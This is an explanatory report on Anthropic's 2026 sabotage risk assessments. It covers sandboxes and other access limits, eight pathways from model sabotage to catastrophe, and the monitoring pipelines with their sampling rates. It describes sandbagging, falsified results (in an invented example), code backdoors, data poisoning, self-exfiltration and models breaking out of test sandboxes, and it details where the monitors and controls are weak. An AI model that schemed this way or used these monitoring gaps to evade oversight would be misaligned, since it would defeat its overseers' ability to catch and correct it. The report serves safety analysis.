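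Governments give models a different sort of access, and Anthropic's main concern there is how models could influence the information and ideas that reach important officials. It believes governments account for a large majority of the risk outside frontier AI developers. A model would have to influence many conversations to change a major decision, whereas a single edit might be enough to damage a training system. Anthropic also expected most governments to use its models in more limited ways than Anthropic itself did, because legislatures and similar bodies are slow to adopt new technology. It said it would reconsider its February assessment if credible evidence emerged that a major government using Claude had come to depend on any language model for high-stakes decisions.

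Anthropic left both of these settings out of its April update because few outside customers had Mythos Preview, then restored them in its August list. Anthropic's ranking of internal use above external use seems right for now, but it depends on how much access other organisations choose to give, which could change even if the models stay the same.

### What each limit on access prevents

Developers can restrain an agent through supervision, which means judging what it does, or containment, which means restricting what it can do. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into containment, because a hard boundary works the same way whether the danger comes from a user, an outside attacker or the model itself. For example, an agent cannot leak a password that never enters the environment where it works.

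A sandbox applies this idea to a whole session. In the sandbox Anthropic built for Claude Code, the agent can read files but can write only within its workspace, and it has no network access by default. It can work largely without interruption within those limits, and permission requests fell by 84%. But people feel safe leaving a contained agent alone, so there may be nobody watching if it gets out through a hole in the boundary. Isolation can also interfere with other defences. When Anthropic put its desktop product Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, customers' security software could not monitor activity inside it.

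Agents that need the internet can be restricted to approved addresses with a website allowlist, but such a list can permit more than its designers intend. Anthropic learned this from an outside report that planted instructions had led Claude Cowork to send a user's files out through a service the list correctly allowed. The well-tested isolation software worked, but a component Anthropic had built itself failed. Anthropic closed the gap and now assumes that approving an address lets an agent use everything available there.

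One form of supervision is a blocking classifier, a model that judges an action before it takes effect and can stop it. The classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode" catches about 83% of overeager behaviour, which means going further than the user wanted. Such behaviour is usually open, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch a model that was trying to hide something.

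As of April, Anthropic had not tested its sandboxes for internal use or its blocking classifiers against the pathways in its risk assessment, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these controls. It still expected them to help a little by making sabotage less likely to succeed and attempts easier to notice afterwards.

A separate set of controls protects model weights, which are valuable to thieves. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server could also run beyond Anthropic's reach. Three of the controls matter most here:

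- Two-person approval: a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, so one compromised account is not enough.
- Limits on outbound data: the network restricts how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Weights can take up several terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. (These speeds are only examples, since Anthropic doesn't publish its limits.)
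- Network separation: systems of different sensitivity sit in separate parts of the network, so a break-in at one does not open the rest. Anthropic runs automatic tests to confirm that new code has not connected machines that should stay apart.

Anthropic designed its model-weight security to defend against human attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. The table shows how much the main controls also restrict a model already working inside the company. The last column is inferred from how each control works, because Anthropic does not publish this information.

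| Limit | What it prevents | Built mainly for | Effect on a model acting as an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Reaching files and systems outside a set area | AI agents | Direct, wherever staff use them |
| Website allowlists | Contacting unapproved addresses | AI agents | Direct, but approved services stay open |
| Blocking classifiers | Actions that the classifier judges dangerous | AI agents | Direct, but some actions get through |
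| Two-person approval | One account obtaining the weights alone | Human attackers and insiders | Strong, unless the second person approves without care |
| Limits on outbound data | Fast copying of very large files | Human attackers | Strong for weights, weak for short texts |
| Network separation | Moving from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one | Human attackers | Strong, unless the task already includes the sensitive system |
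| Hardware login keys and approved devices | Logging in from elsewhere with stolen details | Human outsiders | Weak, because the agent works in a session that is already open |

Anthropic's security standard for model weights, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), covers most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". It does not cover sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. This exclusion is awkward because an agent that helps maintain the training systems might well fit that definition. In February Anthropic partly addressed this concern by saying it did not expect to give Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single human insider without adding safeguards. Two months later it wrote that Mythos Preview occasionally received "relatively sensitive internal access". Mowshowitz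 notes that weight security was still at ASL-3 in the August report, and he is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

Blocking matters most for irreversible harm. If a model inserts a bad line of code, reviewers who read its transcript later may still catch the problem in time, but once the weights are on somebody else's server, they can only establish what happened.

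These limits do little to stop a model from sabotaging work it is allowed to do. A researcher who asks a model to analyse a safety experiment has to give it the data, and a sandbox cannot detect a slanted conclusion. Nor can it detect sabotage in the training data, grades or advice a model produces. Containment therefore works best for protecting credentials, clusters and weights, while people and monitors have to catch a large share of the possible sabotage by examining the work itself.

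Anthropic can also limit access by introducing a model gradually. It now reviews a new model before deploying it internally, and it first used Model 2, its unreleased internal model, only in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this but points out that the early review is much shorter than a full assessment and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

### The security changes announced on 31 August 2026

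In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. At the end of August, Anthropic described the changes it had made since. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

The most direct change is a new blocking classifier for test environments. If it detects a model aggressively probing for a way out, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access, it stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and used unreleased models to look for weaknesses in the isolation software. A check of recent internal tests had found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, though none of these cases had compromised a system outside the sandbox.

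Anthropic slightly modified the classifier for training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. If training penalised a model whenever the classifier caught it, the model might learn to avoid detection and keep the behaviour. Anthropic had paused the riskier environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier.

Other measures in the announcement were part of a company-wide security effort that Anthropic had begun in early April. It started the effort because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because Anthropic's own use of autonomous agents had outgrown the existing controls. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems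 that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

These measures restrain models more directly than the older weight controls did. An agent might use an automated account with standing access, and a cluster that blocks outbound traffic by default stops short messages as well as huge files. Anthropic also now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems as a risk, alongside theft of the weights. However, the April effort had missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran.

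Anthropic has therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow the same practices. By default, tests should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers should verify this before each test, tell the model explicitly what it may and may not access, and use a monitor that can end the test.

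As of 31 August, Anthropic was still changing its internal systems to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the ones it had just described.

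## How one act of tampering could lead to a later catastrophe

Sandboxes and similar limits do not stop a model from doing its assigned work dishonestly. Anthropic therefore also studies what might follow if a model misused its access, and describes eight pathways towards a catastrophe. A model that plants a hole in a company's security, or does mediocre safety research for a year, does not directly kill anyone. Anthropic treats these as intermediate outcomes that create the conditions for something worse, which may come much later and through a different model.

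Nobody can list every catastrophe that a misaligned AI might cause, but very different catastrophes may require the same early steps, which makes those steps a practical focus. A model trying to cause an engineered pandemic or attack power grids, for example, would probably first have to escape supervision or weaken somebody's defences. Those steps happen inside an organisation, where staff can look for them. Anthropic expects the "overwhelming majority" of the risk it is assessing to pass through one of its listed outcomes, or through a similar one that the same protections address. The drawback is that the later steps remain vague, as when Anthropic writes that an escaped model could cause harm "via any of a number of downstream vectors".

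### A falsified result, followed to the end

Anthropic briefly sketches one such chain, in which a model subtly misreports research results, the misreports add up, and staff come to trust a safeguard that the model later exploits. Lynch and colleagues describe a similar worst case, in which Claude models insert bugs or design flawed experiments and the next generation of models is less safe as a result. The example below is invented, with numbers chosen only to show how the steps connect.

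An AI company has built a classifier that blocks dangerous commands before they run. A researcher asks a model to test it on 200 staged cases. The classifier stops 120 of them, or 60%, but the model reports 190, or 95%. Because she had hoped for a number like that and the summary reads well, she doesn't open the logs.

A month later, her managers decide how much freedom to give the company's coding agents. Because they believe the classifier stops 95%, they drop a rule that a person must approve risky commands, which they would have kept if they had known the true figure. Two other teams install the classifier and cite her result instead of repeating the test. This hasn't caused any harm yet, and it won't as long as the agents behave.

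Then the company deploys a more capable successor with wider access. A fault in its training leads it to attempt unauthorised actions in rare circumstances, and it makes 100 such attempts over several months. The managers had planned for a classifier that would miss 5 of these, but it misses 40. In one of the 40, the successor copies its own weights to an outside server. A catastrophe would still require somebody, or the copy itself, to do great harm, which may never happen. But a catastrophe has become more likely, even though the two models didn't need to share an aim or know about each other.

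The researcher could easily have prevented what followed by testing the classifier herself on 20 new cases. It would probably have stopped about 12, and the chance of its stopping 19 or more, in line with the reported rate, was less than one in a thousand. If the error had been found after the managers dropped the approval rule, the company would have had to correct the figure and also review what the agents had done in the meantime. Correcting the figure would no longer have helped once the weights had left the company.

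### How Anthropic rates the pathways

Anthropic rates each pathway by frequency (how often a model would have to misbehave) and complexity (how difficult the hardest single action would be). These ratings are the company's "rough sense", not measurements.

High ratings are reassuring. A model would need a fairly consistent motive to misbehave hundreds of times in unrelated settings, and Anthropic thinks its tests would have found one. To carry out something very difficult, a model would have to avoid obvious errors, keep its plan out of its reasoning text and judge correctly how closely people were watching. Anthropic doubts that Opus 4.6 could do all this reliably. It adds that detecting just a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead the company to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

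Repeated attempts also give reviewers more chances to catch one. If reviewers had a 5% chance of catching any single attempt, they would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of fifty. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which would not hold if reviewers missed all of them for the same reason. By the same logic, a pathway that needed only a single easy act would be the hardest to defend against.

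The table gives the February 2026 ratings for Opus 4.6. "Lack of propensity" means evidence that the model has no inclination to behave this way. The last two columns show how much each factor adds to Anthropic's confidence that the pathway poses no major risk.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
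| Targeted undermining of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors for later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Tampering with research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
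| Swaying government decisions | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

### Spoiling safety research

In diffuse sandbagging, a model deliberately does poor work across a whole field. It might write buggy or slow code, report fake data, spend too long on experiments, pursue unpromising ideas or give a wrong answer when a colleague asks what is causing a bug. Each act is easy but has little effect by itself, so the model would have to do this very often. It would also have to keep the gap between its performance in this field and in others small enough that people didn't investigate. If the field is safety research, it could fall behind while work on more capable models continues at full speed.

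Anthropic thinks selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still take part in all the critical work. Anthropic (2025) had put the limit at triple in its pilot report. Rewarding a model for success on coding and machine-learning tasks somewhat discourages it from holding back on them, and this probably carries over to some safety experiments. But Anthropic does not train its models directly on safety tasks. It is also not confident that it could detect sandbagging by looking for fields in which a model does unusually badly, because research fields differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

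Targeted undermining, such as the falsified classifier test, needs only a few well-chosen acts. A model might insert a very damaging bug, tamper with a small set of experiments to reverse their results, or persuade staff that a suspicious result was to be expected. Anyone who saw the tampering directly would recognise it as misconduct, but it would be rare enough to overlook. Anthropic rates the complexity of targeted undermining as high because, unlike the invented company, it tries not to rely too heavily on any one experiment or line of research, and investigates a finding further as more comes to depend on it.

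Anthropic found no consistent aim in Opus 4.6 that would lead it to attempt sabotage. It considers it plausible that an unusual context could make the model depart from its normal, helpful character and occasionally attempt sabotage, but somewhat unlikely that such contexts would coincide with the best opportunities. On the most crucial tasks, researchers usually work interactively with the model and can see its commands and the results. This protects code and experiments better than it protects the choice of hypotheses or the interpretation of results, where a model can mislead people without running a suspicious command.

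### Preparing the ground for later models

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows about it get into a system. A model could leave one in Anthropic's code for a later misaligned model to find. The first model would gain nothing immediately, but the later one could use the backdoor to pursue any of the other pathways.

Planting a useful backdoor is hard because the later model must be able to notice it much more easily than Anthropic's staff can. A vastly more capable successor could find an obscure weakness, but it could probably break in without help, so the backdoor would add little. The backdoor also has to matter more than the ordinary security flaws already in the code. Anthropic concludes that a model would need considerable strategic skill or many attempts to succeed. Code that affects security is reviewed more consistently than early research code, and standard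 network defences could stop an intruder even if reviewers missed the backdoor.

Mowshowitz is less comfortable with this pathway. He quotes Anthropic's August statement that "such mitigation should be possible" and that the company would invest the necessary resources if required. He wants Anthropic to say in advance when that would be required and what it would then do.

A model that writes or edits its successors' training data could also try to give a later model a harmful aim that appears only in certain predictable circumstances. It would have to supply enough corrupted data to change the successor's behaviour while leaving little that looked suspicious, either in single examples or in the whole dataset. Anthropic doubts that even large amounts of undetectably subtle data could cause acute harm, because the data would have to compete with ordinary training on clean data. In its first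 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning and that the claim was not obviously true. METR dropped the objection in its second review, after Anthropic had revised the report.

Another obstacle is that one session cannot produce enough data to corrupt a successor model, so a single lapse would not be enough unless the model also tampered with a shared internal tool. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much of its training data, though not all, and staff regularly check samples by hand. A corrupted successor would also have to pass later safety tests, which Anthropic expects to be better than today's. Anthropic sensibly gives this last protection little weight because it depends on unfinished research.

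### Getting out of sight

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights, or another model's, to a computer outside the company. To keep running there, the copy would need software to operate it and computing power, which it would have to buy or get through stolen access. Nobody would be monitoring it. Even if the copy achieved nothing, the outside computer might have weak security, and criminals or a hostile government could steal the weights from it.

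The initial copying would take a few very suspicious actions, which is why Anthropic rates the frequency low. Staying in operation afterwards would require sustained work near or beyond the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic considers it very likely that the model's reasoning text would reveal the attempt, and expects visible failures to be much more common than successes. It also argues that the stakes are lower than in most other pathways, and that the benefit of catching a model in the act arguably outweighs the damage from a successful escape. Mowshowitz rejects this argument for newer models, and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything other than "quite bad".

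The pilot tests suggest that a model may be reluctant to escape but willing to keep working once it has escaped. Anthropic saw Opus 4 try to copy itself out only in unusual contexts, where it had come to believe over many turns that this was the ethical choice. But when testers placed it on an outside server with new instructions, it was very likely to pursue whatever goals those instructions set, and it seemed unlikely to delete itself or report what had happened. If another system or a person made the first copy, the model's reluctance to escape would offer no protection.

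In a persistent rogue internal deployment, the unsupervised copy stays on the developer's own machines. It might be a complete copy running on its own chips, or a program with special access to the ordinary model and fewer safeguards. Anthropic counts a deployment that lasts less than a few days as targeted undermining, because a rogue deployment becomes a distinct danger only if it can keep working. That requires repeated effort without being detected. A copy that ran for months would also have to evade safeguards that nobody had planned when it started.

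Anthropic rates monitoring as weak here, although it involves many of the same reviewers and programs as monitoring for targeted undermining. This is because even one successful launch could have serious consequences, so catching only some of the attempts might not be enough.

### Other developers and governments

If another leading AI developer used Claude for important research, most of these routes could exist there too, so Anthropic rates the frequency and complexity as varied. It expects that developer's staff to have a fairly good chance of noticing revealing reasoning text or clumsy actions. Anthropic has only "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether Claude would behave differently when working for a competitor. In these tests, Claude tended to view Anthropic and its leadership more favourably than other developers, but not strongly enough for Anthropic to consider it an inclination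 to sabotage.

The pilot report made its conclusions conditional on no other major developer using Claude at scale. Anthropic left that condition out of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR thought Anthropic should restore it. METR thought the case against this pathway would be substantially weaker if a competitor used Claude widely, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

A model that shaped what government officials read could try to steer policy towards its own interests. It would have to repeatedly make strategic choices about what to show them and their advisers, without the pattern becoming obvious. In assessing this risk, Anthropic relies on its finding that Claude has no such aim and on governments' caution in adopting AI. It acknowledges that an adversary might deliberately train a hidden behaviour into a model to influence a government. Anthropic knows of no successful attack of this kind, but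 it has a limited view of how governments use its models, which makes realistic testing difficult.

### Where the case depends on motive

Diffuse sandbagging and swaying government decisions both have a strong rating for lack of propensity and a weak one for monitoring. Sandbagging is hard to monitor because a transcript of deliberate underperformance can look just like one of honest but mediocre work, and a model may hold back without writing anything about its intention. Attempts to sway government decisions are hard to monitor because Anthropic is unlikely to see the transcripts, even if they would clearly reveal the attempt.

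Lack of motive is a strong defence against both pathways because they require frequent misbehaviour. A model that slanted its advice in thousands of conversations, or held back in most of its safety work, would need a disposition broad enough to appear in tests too. An occasional lapse would do little damage. But in targeted undermining or self-exfiltration, one lapse at the wrong moment might be enough, so a general finding of good behaviour is less reassuring.

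Anthropic rates lack of propensity as strong for three pathways, namely diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and government decisions. METR found significant weaknesses in the reasoning on all three. It mostly agreed that they contributed little risk, but thought Anthropic's alignment assessment was not sensitive enough to give strong assurance that the model lacked the relevant inclinations.

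Anthropic's case also came to depend more on motive between October 2025 and February 2026. In that time, Anthropic lowered seven ratings for other protections (shown below), raised none, and left every rating for lack of propensity unchanged.

| Protection | Pathway | October 2025 (Opus 4) | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited dependence on AI for safety research | Diffuse sandbagging | Moderate | Weak |
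| Monitoring | Self-exfiltration | Strong | Moderate |
| Security of model weights | Self-exfiltration | Moderate | Weak |
| Limited ability to fund and run itself | Self-exfiltration | Moderate | Weak |
| Limited use of Claude | Other AI developers | Moderate | Weak |
| Monitoring | Government decisions | Moderate | Weak |
| Limited use of Claude | Government decisions | Strong | Moderate |

The two sets of ratings are for different models, and some ratings can be expected to fall when a model is more capable and does more of the work. But the protections that weakened are the ones left if a model turns out to have bad motives.

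### What people can still undo

In February Anthropic wrote that most pathways to catastrophe would probably take at least a few days to become irreversible, which gives people time to repeat an experiment, remove a backdoor or discard corrupted data. For threats that develop this slowly, a monitor can miss many attempts and still be useful, because finding one should prompt a search for the others.

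In August Anthropic divided part of its argument into separate claims about reversible threats, irreversible threats and diffuse sandbagging. In Mowshowitz's summary, the argument about irreversible threats narrows to two pathways, self-exfiltration and persistent rogue deployment. A company can switch off a rogue copy on its own machines, but not one on somebody else's server. Even switching a copy off would not undo what it had already done, which might include helping another copy to escape. The company therefore has to detect either kind of act before it is complete or very soon afterwards.

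Anthropic's wording in August places diffuse sandbagging among the reversible threats, although it fits poorly there. Staff can redo any single piece of bad work, but the time is still lost. If sandbagging delayed a safeguard by a year and a dangerous model arrived in the meantime, discovering the cause would help only future projects.

Mowshowitz also doubts the argument about reversible threats. As he reads it, the argument is that a model would have to think about sabotage so much before succeeding once that somebody would catch it. He points out that developers already detect some misaligned behaviour and tolerate it. If early signs of sabotage looked like those familiar faults, monitors might flag them without anyone recognising them as sabotage, and nobody would see a reason to reverse the harm even though it was reversible in principle.

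### The ninth pathway

The pilot report also described a pathway called "Leaks that Sabotage the AI Developer", in which Opus 4 posts internal messages, strategy documents, technical methods or code on the open internet, and Anthropic loses some of its advantage over competitors. This would be a step towards catastrophe only if Anthropic's success makes AI safer overall, which the company stated as an assumption. A critic who thinks Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race would reject that assumption.

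A model can leak a document in a single session, without a consistent motive or a difficult plan, so Anthropic rated both the frequency and the complexity required as low. No other pathway was rated low on both, and Anthropic's general argument is weakest for this combination. Anthropic rated monitoring for leaks as weak and called leaks the "least well-mitigated" of the nine pathways and the most likely to cause a significant incident. But it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

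The evidence about Opus 4's inclinations was mixed. In simulations of extreme wrongdoing, such as executives knowingly letting thousands of people be poisoned to protect a share price, the model sometimes reported its employer to outsiders. Anthropic then gave it instructions resembling those in Claude Code and let it discover apparent evidence of severe misconduct at a fictional AI developer. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run ten times. Even if all 110 runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic noted that when a company debates so much in writing, Claude can read plenty of arguments against the company's decisions.

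By February 2026, the list of pathways no longer included leaks. This may be because leaks were expected to contribute little to catastrophe, or because it was awkward to treat damage to one company as a danger to the world. The remaining pathways still cover some leaks, especially the theft of weights. But the list lost its clearest example of a threat that a model could carry out easily on its first attempt.

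### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic calls its pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk in general. It kept the same eight in its first company-wide report, and all eight were on its August list. So over ten months it removed one pathway and added none, although its models took on much more work.

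Mowshowitz calls the eight pathways "not a bad list of plausible things to go wrong" but objects to the conclusion Anthropic draws from them. He compares the problem to testing in machine learning, where developers use examples they kept out of a system's training because a good score on familiar examples proves little. Anthropic planned for these eight pathways, so he argues that they are not a fair sample of what might go wrong. If it had built its defences without them in mind, success against them would be some evidence of how it would cope with a surprise.

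In February, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe "the space of such risks is deeply understood". It claimed only that the eight pathways it listed, together with others that involve similar risk factors and protections, covered "the vast majority of relevant risk". METR accepted that showing low risk on all eight would indicate low sabotage risk overall. In the pilot, Anthropic had gone further, claiming that its evidence could support an argument that any severe sabotage pathway had been largely mitigated.

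The narrower claim is easier to defend but harder to check, because people can't tell whether existing protections cover a new pathway until someone has thought of it. For example, a model that prepares briefings for Anthropic's own executives might slant them to bring forward the release of its successor. This resembles the government pathway, but it lacks one of the main protections there, which is officials' caution about adopting AI. Limits on outbound data would not help. The evidence about the model's motives would still apply, since a model with no inclination to mislead officials probably has none to mislead executives.

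The narrower claim is therefore strongest for protections that concern the model itself, and weakest for those built around a particular system or action. If nobody has foreseen a pathway, most of the assurance would have to come from the alignment tests, so METR's doubts about how sensitive those tests are apply here too.

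## How Anthropic monitors its models' work

Claude takes far more actions inside Anthropic than people could read, so other Claude models do most of the reading, picking out suspicious transcripts and passing a few to a researcher. Anthropic calls this offline or asynchronous monitoring, because the actions have already taken effect by the time anyone reviews them. It can alert staff that a model deleted a file, so that they can restore it and look for similar cases, but it can't prevent the deletion.

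### The February 2026 pipeline, step by step

The system that Anthropic described in February monitored Claude Code, the tool staff most often used to let Anthropic's models take consequential actions. Each time Claude edited code or ran a command, there was at least a 10% chance that a supervising model, Claude Opus 4.5, would check the action for misalignment. The system covered more than 90% of employees. Some had opted out, for example because they worked with user data whose privacy the monitor could not yet adequately protect.

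The supervisor read the whole session up to the sampled action, so it covered much more than 10% of what the models did. Suppose the engineer who wanted her data script fixed had a session with thirty edits and commands, each with an independent 10% chance of being sampled. The supervisor would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of looking at her session at least once. Reading the earlier steps also helps the supervisor judge the later ones. For example, deleting a folder looks less alarming if the engineer asked for it ten steps before.

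This produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed the common kinds of false alarm. For example, a model might be flagged for opening a password file when somebody had asked it to replace the passwords.

Sonnet 4.5 then summarised the remaining transcripts recursively. Recursive summarisation splits a long session into pieces, summarises each piece and then summarises the summaries, until the result is short enough for a person to read. If the first stage leaves out a detail, later stages cannot recover it.

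Finally, a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. The researcher worked in AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of models that might be trying to undermine their human supervisors.

A person read 20 of the 10,000 flags in full, or about one in 500. This ratio understates the human review, because many of the other flags were false alarms, the researcher also saw summaries, and a single session could probably trigger several flags. But models settled almost every case, and the researcher knew most of the others only through a model's description. These were all Claude models, so they might share blind spots with one another and with the model they were checking.

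Anthropic said it had not directly trained Opus 4.6 to look good to these monitors. Such training might have taught the model to evade them. Training and monitoring were not completely separate, however, because language models with different instructions from the monitors' had graded some of Opus 4.6's ordinary training tasks.

### The April and August versions

By April, Anthropic had split the first stage between two monitors. One reads only the completion, which is the text a model produces in a single turn, including its reasoning text and any command it issues. The other also reads the prompt, which is the model's full input for that turn, including the engineer's request and the earlier steps. The completion-only monitor has much less to read, which is probably why Anthropic can run it on every completion with reasoning text from its most common agent programs. Anything it flags goes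 to the other monitor.

The full-context monitor also samples 25% of the turns in which one of these agents uses a tool to take an action. If the selections were independent, it would have about a 94% chance of sampling at least one turn in a session with ten such turns. The sampling rate is much lower for the rest of Anthropic's internal traffic.

The table compares the three versions. The August figures come from a cybersecurity blog's commentary on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

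| | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models doing the first check | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 (completion only) and Opus 4.8 (full context) |
| Common agents, completion only | No separate monitor | All completions with reasoning text | All completions with reasoning text |
| Common agents, full context | At least 10% of edits and commands in Claude Code | 25% of turns with actions | 25% of turns with actions |
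| Other traffic with signs of tool use, completion only | None described | 5% of completions with reasoning text | 5% of completions with reasoning text |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use, full context | None described | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Remaining traffic, full context | None described | 0.02% | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |
| Transcripts people read each week | About 20 | About 50 | About 50 |

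Between February and April, Anthropic extended monitoring beyond Claude Code and more than doubled the number of transcripts people read. Between April and August, the sampling rates stayed the same, and the main change was that the full-context monitor moved to a newer model. That monitor covered most of the prompts from common agents in April and about half of their tokens (the word fragments that models process) in August. Because one figure counts prompts and the other counts tokens, the difference doesn't show that coverage fell.

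Anthropic also changed the full-context monitor so that it now writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The share of internal traffic it flags then rose from 0.3% to 1%, although the model being monitored had also changed. As of April, a second stage discarded about 95% of this monitor's flags and sent around 30 summaries a week to a researcher. The same filter would have reduced February's 10,000 flags to about 500, still many more than the number of transcripts people read.

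People were still reading about 50 transcripts a week in August, although staff had started using Model 2 heavily by then. If agent work grew over those months, people were reading a smaller share of it.

Weekly human review is slow compared with an agent that can issue a command every few seconds. Anthropic made its clearest gain in speed outside this pipeline, with the blocking classifiers for its cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had also extended offline monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent work by its most advanced models. The August report covered only the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic gave no new sampling rates with the announcement.

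### Monitoring during training and evaluations

The monitoring pipeline for staff use covers only a minority of the work agents do in sandboxes. In April it did not cover most evaluations or any reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Each task comes with an environment, which includes the model's tools and the rule for scoring its attempts.

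Anthropic reviews these environments before training starts. An automated check looks for tasks on which a model could score well by cheating, and for scoring rules that don't match the instructions. A separate check tests whether a task would reward a model for gaining power or for pursuing goals that extend far into the outside world. For Mythos Preview, no environment scored highly on this second check. During training, monitors examine the model's attempts, and Anthropic uses the same tools to filter the example answers the model also learns from. This can remove the cause of a bad habit before the model picks it up. Anthropic warned that the training monitors might not reliably catch rare but serious incidents.

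In spring 2026 the review process fell behind because Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide each flagged case. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults that included cheating opportunities and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer than necessary.

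The overhaul also addressed accidental training on the model's reasoning text, which had occurred in a fraction of Anthropic's training runs. Such training can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, and the monitors rely partly on the reasoning text to determine why a model acted. Anthropic traced the problem to several configuration errors and added technical safeguards to prevent a repeat.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had automated reviewers check only a sample of transcripts afterwards. As of April, it was logging every reinforcement learning attempt and most evaluations, so staff could search the records later, provided nobody had tampered with them.

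Staff needed those logs after the unauthorised access incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches. In the first, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

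Complete logs make such a search possible, but somebody has to decide to run it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the first incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look. He therefore doubts the company's assurance that its monitoring would reveal a model that had started to misbehave badly.

### Checks that use other evidence

Transcript monitors can use only what is in the transcript, while an engineer also knows what she wanted, how the system normally behaves and whether the result was useful. Anthropic's staff report strange behaviour with a thumbs-down button or in internal Slack channels, and are especially likely to do so in their first few days with a new model. A new model usually goes through days or weeks of gradual adoption before it becomes the default, so many of these reports arrive while fewer people depend on it. But in February Anthropic had made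 only a modest effort to test how reliable the reports were, and it wasn't confident that staff would report every important kind of problem.

Code review examines what a session produced. A person reviews each change before it enters Anthropic's shared codebase, and a Claude model also checks it for common errors, obvious security holes and differences between its stated purpose and its actual effects. Review is possible even if nobody recorded the session, and reviewers see the finished change in one piece, whereas a transcript may spread it over dozens of edits. Suppose a model describes a change as tidying up a log, but the change also switches the log off for one program. A reviewer could notice this without knowing the model's reasoning.

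As of February, the automated review could not block a change. Human review covered the large majority of the important code for infrastructure and model development, but only some research code. This is because staff merge research code into the shared codebase less consistently. The gap matters because a model trying to undermine a safety experiment might need to alter only research code.

Anthropic automatically tests whether the system follows security rules, such as the rule that certain machines must stay apart. These tests measure what the system does, so an innocent explanation in the code or transcript does not affect the result. They work only for rules that somebody has thought to write down.

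The security team monitors activity on Anthropic's servers and employees' computers. It uses its tools mainly to detect outside hackers and malicious staff, but the tools record activity whether a person or a model causes it. An agent that ran without a transcript could therefore still trigger an alert, which the team could try to trace to its source. The tools are less useful when an agent works through an engineer's account on an approved task, because its activity may look like the engineer's.

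Unusual computer use can be another warning sign. A model that copied its weights to an outside server would use a lot of outgoing bandwidth, and employees who watch for heavy traffic might notice. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of individual machines so that staff could see unexpected behaviour as it happened. This monitoring would not help detect a slanted research summary, which needs no extra bandwidth or chips.

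Some problems are found only later, when an engineer returns to old code or an AI system searches it for bugs. Staff also review research results and data because they know the model's usual faults. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview often wrote insecure code and overstated research results. It also made simple mistakes that caused safety measures to look less promising than they were. Because of these faults, researchers have a practical reason to check the same results that a saboteur would want to distort.

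In February Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers were studying its deployed models at any given time, in ways that might expose serious misalignment. Model 2 gets much less of this scrutiny because Anthropic has not released it.

### The review before wide internal use

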